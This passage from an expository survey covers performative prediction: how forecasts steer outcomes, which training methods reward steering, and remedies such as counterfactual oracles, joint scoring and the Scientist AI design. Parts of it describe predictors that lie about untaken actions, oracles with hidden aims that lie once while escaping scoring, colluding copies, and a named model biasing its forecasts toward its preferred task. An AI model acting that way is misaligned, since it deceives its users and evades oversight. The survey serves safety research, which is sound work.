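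    slope = −0.7 / q + 0.3 / (1 − q)

The slope is zero when *q* is 0.7, so gradient descent leaves the model where it is.

This is true even if reconciliations are much easier to predict. Say the model also loses an average of 3 on the details of a quarrel and 1 on the details of a reconciliation. Its total loss then depends on how often it publishes each forecast:

| Share of forecasts that predict a quarrel | Loss on which event happens | Loss on the details | Total |
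|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 2.4 | 3.01 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 1.6 | 2.21 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Publishing only forecasts of reconciliation would cut the loss by two thirds. But the training program calculates the gradient from outcomes already recorded, so the gradient leaves out the effect of forecasts on later outcomes. Training would therefore make the model better at predicting the details of quarrels without making quarrels less common.

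The share can still drift by chance. If developers retrain on only ten outcomes and eight happen to be quarrels, the next model will forecast quarrels 80% of the time. After enough rounds, the model will forecast only one of the two events. If each new model copies the share in its data, there is a 70% chance that the last one will forecast only quarrels, because the drift favors neither event. A real network's inductive bias could make it favor one, and the contributor still expected simpler fixed points to get more weight.

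### Selecting predictors by their results

Other procedures do reward the predictor for steering. Suppose developers create a thousand networks with random parameters, let each publish its own forecasts, and keep the one with the lowest loss. If the networks are otherwise alike, they will keep one that nearly always forecasts a reconciliation. Each network's score already includes the effect of its forecasts on the staff, so nobody has to calculate that effect.

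Reinforcement learning can do the same with a single network. It tries different forecasts and raises the probability of those that earn more reward. Forecasts of reconciliation lead to smaller losses here, so the network would learn to publish them more often.

In the bank-run example, selection by log loss would favour the exaggerated forecast of about 97.3%, while repeated retraining would approach an accurate one.

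However, ordinary retraining can still make the world more predictable if people follow some forecasts more readily than others. Suppose a man reads a forecast each morning of how he will spend the day. If it predicts his usual routine, he follows the routine. If it predicts something unusual, he does it half the time and otherwise follows the routine. When the predictor forecasts the routine on 50% of days, he follows it on 75%. If developers retrain the predictor to forecast the routine on 75% of days, he follows it on 87.5%, and with further retraining the share approaches 100%. His days become more predictable because of how he responds to forecasts, not because predictable days improve the predictor's score. If he found unusual forecasts easier to follow, the same retraining would move him away from his routine.

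### Retraining towards an accurate forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues studied several procedures that treat the outcome's probability as fixed while updating the forecast. One is the full retraining from the loan example, which replaces each forecast with the probability it led to. Another is repeated gradient descent, which moves the forecast only part of the way toward that probability at each step.

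Whether a predictor's forecasts settle can depend on how far it moves them at each update. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a traffic jam, so that a 30% forecast of a jam leads to a 70% chance of one, and a 70% forecast leads to a 30% chance. A predictor that starts at 30% and always switches fully to the last actual probability would alternate between 30% and 70% forever. If it instead moves a tenth of the way each time, its forecast rises to 34%, then 37.2%, and gradually approaches 50%, which is accurate.

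Oesterheld and colleagues also studied regret, which measures how much better a forecaster could have done in hindsight. In their setting, a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average prediction error does. They contrast this with work by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022), in which learners with vanishing regret approach the forecast that scores best when its influence on outcomes is counted. The results differ because Oesterheld and colleagues score alternative reports on the outcomes that actually occurred, so the forecaster learns to be accurate, while Jagadeesan and colleagues score them on the outcomes those reports would have led to, so it learns to steer.

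Prediction markets, where traders bet on events, give a similar result. If each trader has only a small influence on the price, the market settles close to a fixed point.

### Experiments with an outer loop

The best-known experiments on this problem are fairly old and use very small learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They asked whether changing the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive without changing the loss.

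In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first, which lowers the total to about 1.25.

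Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that went above 0.5 had a lower error later, so the outer loop copied it. With large populations, the learners often ended up manipulating the first number.

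The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. It did with ordinary training, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

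The outer loop had the same effect when it evaluated learners after every step, so evaluating them over a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperators tend to have higher scores at any given moment, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

A test of this idea used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Repeated defection earns −1/2 a round and repeated cooperation earns 0, which can mask the immediate advantage of defecting. Optimizing only the present reward was therefore not enough to keep the incentive hidden.

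A third experiment simulated a news service that predicts which kind of article each user will click on. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones caused less change than learners trained without the population-based method, perhaps because a learner has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from the shift. Because the shifts were built into the simulation, it shows that selection can amplify them, but not how large they are on a real news site.

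Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one makes its environment easier to predict, another learner soon gets the benefit. In the first two tests, this reduced manipulation to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

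People can also act as the outer loop. Suppose a company gives several versions of a forecaster to different groups of users and keeps the version whose forecasts come true most often. If the forecasts influence users, the company may be selecting for steering, even if it trained every version on stored data. Comparing the versions on the same held-out records would avoid this, since no version could have influenced those records. The incentive to steer is therefore a practical failure of neutrality that comes from how developers train and select predictors, and they can change those methods without giving up accuracy on the stored data.

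### Models retrained on their own text

Language models increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this strengthens a model's tendencies. They gave each starting model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a low opinion of humanity. They then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and had another language model rate the trait from 1 to 100.

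When the models learned to imitate the text and each new one started from the same original parameters, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. In one set of 270 runs where the models wrote free-form documents, it grew by at least 15 points in only 12. Small changes in the data could also stop the growth. Superstitious optimism increased in a model that started with 24 examples of the trait, but with two more examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. With more data, a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds without growing. This looks a lot like the drift in the quarrel example, where small samples vary by chance and large ones reproduce what was already there.

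The results were different when the models learned from preferences. Each round trained the model towards answers from its latest version and away from answers from the original model. When the developers kept each round's parameters, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original parameters each round mostly prevented this growth. Imitation stops changing a model once the model matches its data, but a comparison with the original model can keep moving it further away.

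There is also evidence that bias can grow without preference training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which political bias increased over repeated rounds, even when the researchers controlled for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow from training on generated text. The experiment used GPT-2, which is much older and smaller than current models. Roe and colleagues' models were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and nobody acted on a model's forecasts in either study.

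Real data can stop a loop from running away, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains when discussing earlier work and its own results on language models. The predictor in the earlier example forecasts a quarrel 70% of the time. Suppose only 40% of such disputes would end in a quarrel without a forecast. If half of each round's data comes from disputes where nobody saw a forecast, the share of quarrels falls to 55%, then 47.5%, and approaches 40%. With no such data, it would stay near 70% or drift.

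Data that a predictor has influenced can also mislead developers about people outside the sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing users react to its predictions. People who haven't joined yet may react too. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while everyone else makes them false. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, although retraining on the altered sample can sometimes improve generalization guarantees.

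### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A predictor can change the world for the worse even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then reserves treatment for the patients with the best forecasts. Radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours more, but their forecasts are worse, so they are less likely to get it.

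Suppose the centre has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and used to treat them all. With treatment, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without treatment, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours do.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
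| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Discrimination is how well a model tells survivors from non-survivors. AUC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The model appears to have improved because the patients it ranked lower now die more often. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, such harmful models sometimes raised AUC by more than 0.1, without unusually large treatment effects.

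A hospital that monitored only the AUC might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. If the centre had treated nobody before and now used the model to treat patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival would rise from 20% to 40%. But if 65% of the other patients survive without treatment, the AUC would fall from 0.73 to 0.63.

A calibration check would reveal the harm in the first case, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. Hospitals therefore can't take continued calibration as a sign of better care. If the centre retrains the model, the new forecasts will be 70% and 20%, and the centre will keep withholding treatment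 from the same patients. These forecasts are a fixed point, perfectly accurate under the policy they support, yet patients are still worse off than before deployment.

The proofs assume that the model adds one yes-or-no feature to a policy of treating everyone or no one, which is simpler than most medical decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the model directly in a trial, by randomly choosing which caregivers have access to it and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups.

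### Errors that nobody notices

People often discover that a forecast was mistaken when the outcome differs from it. A self-fulfilling forecast removes this warning. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call the resulting mistakes "errors without error signals". Anyone who believed the forecast expected the outcome, so they have no reason to investigate it.

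In one of their examples, doctors predict that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Even if everyone involved understands that the forecast led to the decision, they can't learn from the death whether the forecast was right. Suppose doctors make this prediction for 100 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered with continued support. If they withdraw support from all 100, their records will show a poor outcome every time. A model that learns from these records will be more confident of a poor outcome than the doctors should have been.

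A forecast can also change what people record without changing what happens. If police send extra patrols to an area where a computer predicts more crime, they may record more offences there even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. The prediction then seems correct, and the new records support sending extra patrols there again.

Zezulka and Genin compare two cases in which a forecast affects who gets help in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. In Switzerland, workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, though they stood to benefit most. If officials used risk forecasts to justify giving those places to others, the high-risk workers would be more likely to stay unemployed, and the forecasts would remain accurate "for the wrong reason".

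The other case concerns pneumonia patients with asthma, whose records show a low risk of death because hospitals used to send them straight to intensive care. If doctors relied on a forecast based on those records and sent these patients home, more of them would die. Zezulka and Genin think this kind of error is easier to catch, despite the harm it would do, because the deaths would contradict the forecast.

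Medical progress can go unnoticed for the same reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. This rule excludes some people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital won't see it in its own data, because none of them receive the treatment.

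According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a forecast can prevent doctors from learning even when it changes only how an outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw support from a patient who would have died anyway, the result is the same, but they can't find out what continued treatment would have done.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This leaves a model with less data, so records of patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast become especially valuable. These records will become rarer as doctors trust the model more.

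## Scoring and questioning methods that remove the reward for steering

The most informative records for a predictor are those that its own forecasts didn't influence. Developers can create such records by hiding a random sample of forecasts and scoring the predictor only on those. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) calls such a system a counterfactual oracle. Other researchers propose asking for a separate forecast for each possible response, or making predictors compete.

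### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle answers each question before a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people see it, but the oracle first receives a reward of zero and shuts down. On rare occasions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, nobody reads the answer, and an automated system later uses a proper scoring rule to score it against what happened.

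The oracle's reward depends only on answers that are erased before anyone reads them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody read the answer.

In the bank-run example, suppose the risk of a run is 5% when the newspaper prints nothing. The AI's best report is then 5%, instead of an exaggerated 97%. It also no longer has to choose between the accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, because the question now has only one right answer. But 5% stops being accurate once the newspaper prints it, because the risk would rise to about 8.5% under the example's response function.

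Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, profits ranged from 0 to 25. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, and its error on them fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts didn't. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

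Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the answer in a way that makes it false. In the sandbag example, if the neighbours would do nothing without a forecast, the oracle reports a 90% risk, and they respond by laying sandbags, which cuts the risk to 45%. The forecast works as a warning, but a farmer deciding whether to cut the hay early needs the 45% figure.

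The method also needs outcomes to score. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment and record the result even when an erasure hides the answer. Developers can score a forecast about opening the sluice gate only if the keeper sometimes opens it when nobody has read the forecast. If one question in 100 leads to an erasure, they need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Users then never lose an answer, but the answers depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

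Other oracles can undermine the method. If users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on how people will react to the second's, so it no longer describes a world without forecasts. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raises a similar worry about oracles with different owners. Unless the owners hide their answers at the same times, each oracle learns from occasions when people were reading the others' answers, and all of them could eventually learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

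### A forecast for each possible response

A counterfactual oracle covers only the case in which nobody responds to its answer. Boeken and colleagues study forecasters who give a separate probability for each response, and use an epidemic as an example. Suppose a major outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the actual probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly report a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Both figures remain correct when officials read them and impose distancing.

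This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision. If the public also reads the forecast and some people stay at home because of it, the forecast affects the outbreak through their behaviour too, and the forecaster would have to condition on that as well.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, given a diagram of what can influence what, a correct conditional forecast exists in every world that fits the diagram if and only if the conditioning variable blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If a path stays open, the outcome in at least one of these worlds responds to the forecast in a way that makes every forecast false, though other worlds may still have a correct one. If the variable blocks every path, each world has exactly one correct forecast, so the forecaster cannot choose among fixed points.

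A hidden common cause can also open a path. Suppose the officials see hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. After a reassuring forecast, they impose distancing only if the reports are alarming, so distancing is a sign of a bad outbreak. After an alarming forecast, they impose distancing regardless of the reports, so it tells us much less about the outbreak. Unless distancing is perfectly effective, the right forecast for what happens under distancing then depends on which forecast the officials read. Boeken and colleagues assume in their later results that there is no such hidden cause, and they admit that in practice it may be hard to justify the claim that a variable blocks every path.

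### Lies about actions that nobody takes

The wrapper formula already uses conditional forecasts, one for each action. But ordinary proper scores may not reward a predictor for getting them right, because the forecasts affect which action the wrapper takes, and only that action has an outcome to check.

In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm (2010), action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The user takes the action with the higher forecast chance of success. A lower Brier score is better.

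| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by giving a falsely low forecast for A, because the user then chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict. This halves the user's chance of success, but nobody can detect the false forecast from the records, because B succeeds 25% of the time, as forecast, and nobody tries A.

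The forecast for the chosen action can be wrong too. If people respond to every nearly accurate forecast by choosing an action whose outcome is hard to predict, a forecaster may score better by misreporting the outcome of a more predictable action so that people choose it instead. Boeken and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no ordinary score that rewards predictable outcomes can guarantee correct forecasts, even when the conditioning variable blocks every path.

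One of the two remedies rewards the forecaster mostly for how well things turn out for the user, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, if a success is worth 1, the two actions differ in expected value by 0.25, so a bonus of at most 0.2 is too small to make the lie worthwhile. However, this method ties the score to one user's goal. A predictor that scored higher when the bird reserve did well would have a reason to steer the hay farmer towards a wet meadow.

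The other remedy keeps the goal out of the score. It uses the fact that the expected Brier score has two parts:

    (forecast − true probability)² + true probability × (1 − true probability)

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. In the table, the error for the chosen action is zero in both rows, so the difference in score comes entirely from unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues estimate the second part from the data and subtract it, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the user towards B.

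This estimate needs at least two outcomes for each action, so it can't help with a decision people make only once. It also doesn't penalise the lie if nobody ever takes A. To make honesty strictly better, the user has to take every action sometimes, including any that might be disastrous.

### Predictors that compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the unit trains its model by gradient descent, the forecast for these patients keeps crossing the threshold, because a forecast above 70% lowers the actual risk to 20%, while a forecast below 70% leaves it at 90%.

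A predictor that minimised its expected Brier score would be worse for these patients. It would report a risk of death of exactly 70%, just low enough to prevent extra care, and 90% of them would die. Its expected score would be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any higher report.

Conditional forecasts alone don't remove the reward for steering. Suppose the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the unit provides the care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds it and the expected score improves to 0.09.

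Hudson's solution is to score two or more predictors against each other. With two, each one's joint score is the other's Brier score minus its own, so the joint scores always add up to zero. If the predictors disagree about an option, the unit believes the more favourable forecast, and it then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose both correctly report a 90% risk without extra care:

| First predictor's risk with care | Second predictor's risk with care | Unit's choice | Actual risk | First predictor's joint score | Second predictor's joint score |
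|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors misreport their forecasts, either one can gain 0.56 by reporting truthfully instead. Neither gains by steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome, because that improves both Brier scores equally and the improvements cancel out.

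The theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its score by changing only its own report. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. The joint score doesn't refer to the user's goal, so the same predictors could serve the farmer and the reserve. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can work for every set of preferences, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

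A predictor has less incentive to be accurate about options the user rejects, but large errors are still risky. If its forecast for a rejected option is inaccurate enough, a rival predictor can gain by making that option look attractive, so that the user tries it and exposes the error. A user who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose randomly among the acceptable ones, without ever having to risk a disastrous one.

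Vague options would still let the predictor steer the user. Someone who asks only which restaurant to visit might order a cheap dish because the predictor said the food would be disappointing. There are far more specific options, but the user can find the best one by repeatedly splitting them into two groups and asking about each group. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million options, and would help a wrapper that has to choose among many long plans.

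### Tests of joint scoring

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network with random parameters set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences chose actions using the forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering during training by including in the gradient each forecast's effect on the user's choice.

With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The user's results also stopped improving early. With joint scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the user ended up better off.

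In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. One version of joint scoring randomly switched off parts of a model's network to produce two slightly different forecasts, then compared them. This reduced steering faster and further than only removing the reward for it. Hudson suggests that when the two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one gains if the user takes that action, which helps to correct false forecasts the model had already learned to give. The simulation is very simple, and Hudson calls for tests with real data.

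### Different information and shared aims

The theorem assumes that all predictors have the same information, and its conclusion can fail when they don't. Suppose one predictor in the intensive care example knows the true risks, the other always reports 50%, and the unit averages their forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the unit chooses extra care and the informed predictor's joint score is 0.09. If it instead claims a 95% risk with extra care, the averages become 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the unit withholds the care. The informed predictor's joint score then rises to 0.16, because its rival's 50% forecast does worse without extra care, when the true risk is 90%.

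Another problem with averaging is that three or more predictors might all understate the value of the best action by so much that no single one can correct the average. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that this understatement can't last if groups of predictors can change their reports together, since all but one of them could raise their scores by reporting honestly.

Predictors can't raise their total score by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. But they also lose nothing by telling the same lie, as the first row of the table shows. If two predictors both had some other reason to prevent extra care, they could prevent it this way and still score as well as two honest ones.

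| Method | What the forecasts describe | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | A world in which nobody reads the answer | Unread answers with outcomes to check, and no other oracle influencing those outcomes |
| Conditional forecasts | What follows each response | Knowledge of every path from forecast to outcome, and a score that doesn't reward lies about untaken actions |
| Joint scoring | What follows each response | Specific options, and predictors that share information but don't collude |

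Each method removes an incentive to steer, but a network trained with it could still have an aim of its own. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this among the problems that erasures leave unsolved. Random erasures stop an oracle from waiting for a question that it knows nobody will score. But if each question has a 1% chance of erasure, an oracle with a hidden aim could lie once, at a decisive moment, with a 99% chance that people would read the lie and never score it.

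With joint scoring, developers could use two copies of one network so that both predictors have the same information. But the copies would also share any hidden aim, and might be able to give the same deliberately false prediction without communicating.

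## The Scientist AI proposal for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

The Scientist AI is a design meant to keep a predictor from acquiring an aim. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it, and Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that it is safe. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the ideal to the law of gravity, under which an apple falls the same way no matter who is beneath the tree.

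The Scientist AI proposal puts all the goals in an ordinary program wrapped around a predictor, and it adds conditions on how developers prepare the predictor's data and train it.

### Separating facts from claims

Whereas a language model predicts what someone would write, the Scientist AI's predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and outputs the probability that it is true. To train it, developers would first sort their data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something someone said, with the source and date. For example, the data would include the statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward as a claim the Flat Earth Society made in 2025, not as a fact.

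The predictor has to explain these records. When a record shows that someone claimed X, a second trained component, the Explainer, must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the meadow flooded last night. A warden would report a flood 90% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't. Someone selling flood insurance would report a flood 90% of the time if there was one and 60% of the time if there wasn't. A flood report from the warden raises the probability to 82%, but the same report from the seller raises it only to 27%.

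This could solve the problem in the midnight sluice gate example, where a text model raised its estimate of the probability of a drowning because people open gates at midnight mostly in thrillers. The converted data records a thriller only as words that a novelist wrote. A question in the form reserved for facts is about the river itself, so the hour should change the answer only if it affects the danger there.

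However, there are few verified facts about psychology or politics, so the predictor would have to learn what the factual form means from subjects like mathematics, then apply it to the rest. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that if this didn't work well, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. But it could also confidently answer whether a careful expert would write X, instead of whether X is true. In mathematics, these two questions nearly always have the same answer, so the predictor can't learn from those examples which one the factual form means.

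Bengio (2025) raised a similar worry in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the unobserved statements would drift. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues respond that one fact about the world can explain what many people say in many languages, so training should favour it over a separate account of each speaker. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent under translation and paraphrase.

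Nobody has fully specified the conversion either. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but give no algorithm, and their examples show how hard it is to separate verified facts from claims. They count "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, yet they want scientific theories to enter the data as claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would classify whole sources, such as a database of proofs, instead of judging each sentence, and that a small percentage of errors shouldn't make much difference.

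### Training that ignores consequences

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement should have given the data and a prior. The loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question.

Training is consequence-invariant if no training signal depends on what a prediction causes after release. This rules out rewarding a forecast for coming true, or choosing between versions of a predictor by how well they did in use. Developers can still record what happened after a forecast and add it to a later predictor's training data, but only as an ordinary observation.

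The predictor still has to forecast its own effects. Training therefore includes questions that specify which forecast is released, such as how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed a forecast of 60%. Each of these questions has a single right answer, even when several forecasts would be accurate if published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is still an open problem.

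### The program that holds the goals

The program around the predictor, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, selects which questions the predictor gets and which answers are released. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted harm. In the bank-run example, where 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate, this would select 10% if the designers count a run as a harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, regardless of its consequences. That would presumably be 60%, the closest to even odds, and it would leave a run more likely than not.

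This moves the choice between the two criteria out of the predictor and into code that someone can read and change. The choice still isn't neutral, because neither criterion serves the regulator and the investor equally.

The program also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how likely some harm would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, and a 30% chance that giving the user this estimate would lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the program would return "no prediction".

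Because the guardrail compares two risks, it depends on the predictor accounting for the effects of its own answers. A predictor that wrongly treated its answers as having no effect would give the same risk in both cases, and the guardrail would release everything. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, together the answers could multiply those odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that even an ideal predictor's answers would together stay within a limit.

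### Symmetry and the random walk

Bengio and colleagues also formally define consequence-invariance. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives each event the same probability as its counterpart under any swap of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. One such swap exchanges heads and tails for a coin that nobody has tossed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail this test, because its coin-flip forecasts favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior always passes. A predictor that answers 50% to everything also passes, so passing doesn't show that a predictor is good.

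Their main example is an object that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. If it publishes any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the object without being inaccurate. For instance, it could bring the object to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the object was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

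In this example, the prior treats left and right as mirror images. The probability of a step right from −5 must then equal the probability of a step left from +5:

| Where the forecasts steer the object | Step right from −5 | Step left from +5 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To +10 | 75% | 25% | No |
| To 0 | 75% | 75% | Yes |

The symmetry rules out steering the object towards +10 but not towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It would also allow forecasts that push the object away from 0 on both sides. So even an invariant predictor could work much better for a wrapper designed to keep the object near 0 than for one designed to keep it far away, or the reverse.

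The protection is stronger in a second example, where the positions form a circle and a random shift decides where the object starts. No position is special, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one. Real situations have fewer such symmetries. We can swap the random events that help decide whether a meadow floods, but a wet meadow and a dry one aren't interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the predictor's questions can express, but they don't analyse this.

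Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process, not of the predictor itself, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. If the starting networks favour neither side, invariant training is no more likely to produce a predictor that steers to +10 than one that steers to −10, but it could still produce either. They therefore need a separate argument that such predictors are rare.

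### The bound on dangerous predictors

They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. They then group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is:

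    chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

In the proof, the trained predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most C × R whichever band it ends up in, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R.

The result depends heavily on C, as these invented numbers show:

| R | C | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | One million | One in a million |
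| One in a trillion | One billion | One in a thousand |
| One in a trillion | One trillion | 1, so no protection |

Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once we assume a limit on C. Some limit nearly always exists, because no share can exceed 100%, so the important question is whether C is far smaller than 1/R. They give no measured value for C or R and say neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise says the case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

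This bound is needed because, in practice, no trained predictor fully converges on the posterior. A predictor that did wouldn't need the bound, because it would be safe if the posterior itself was safe behind the guardrail.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

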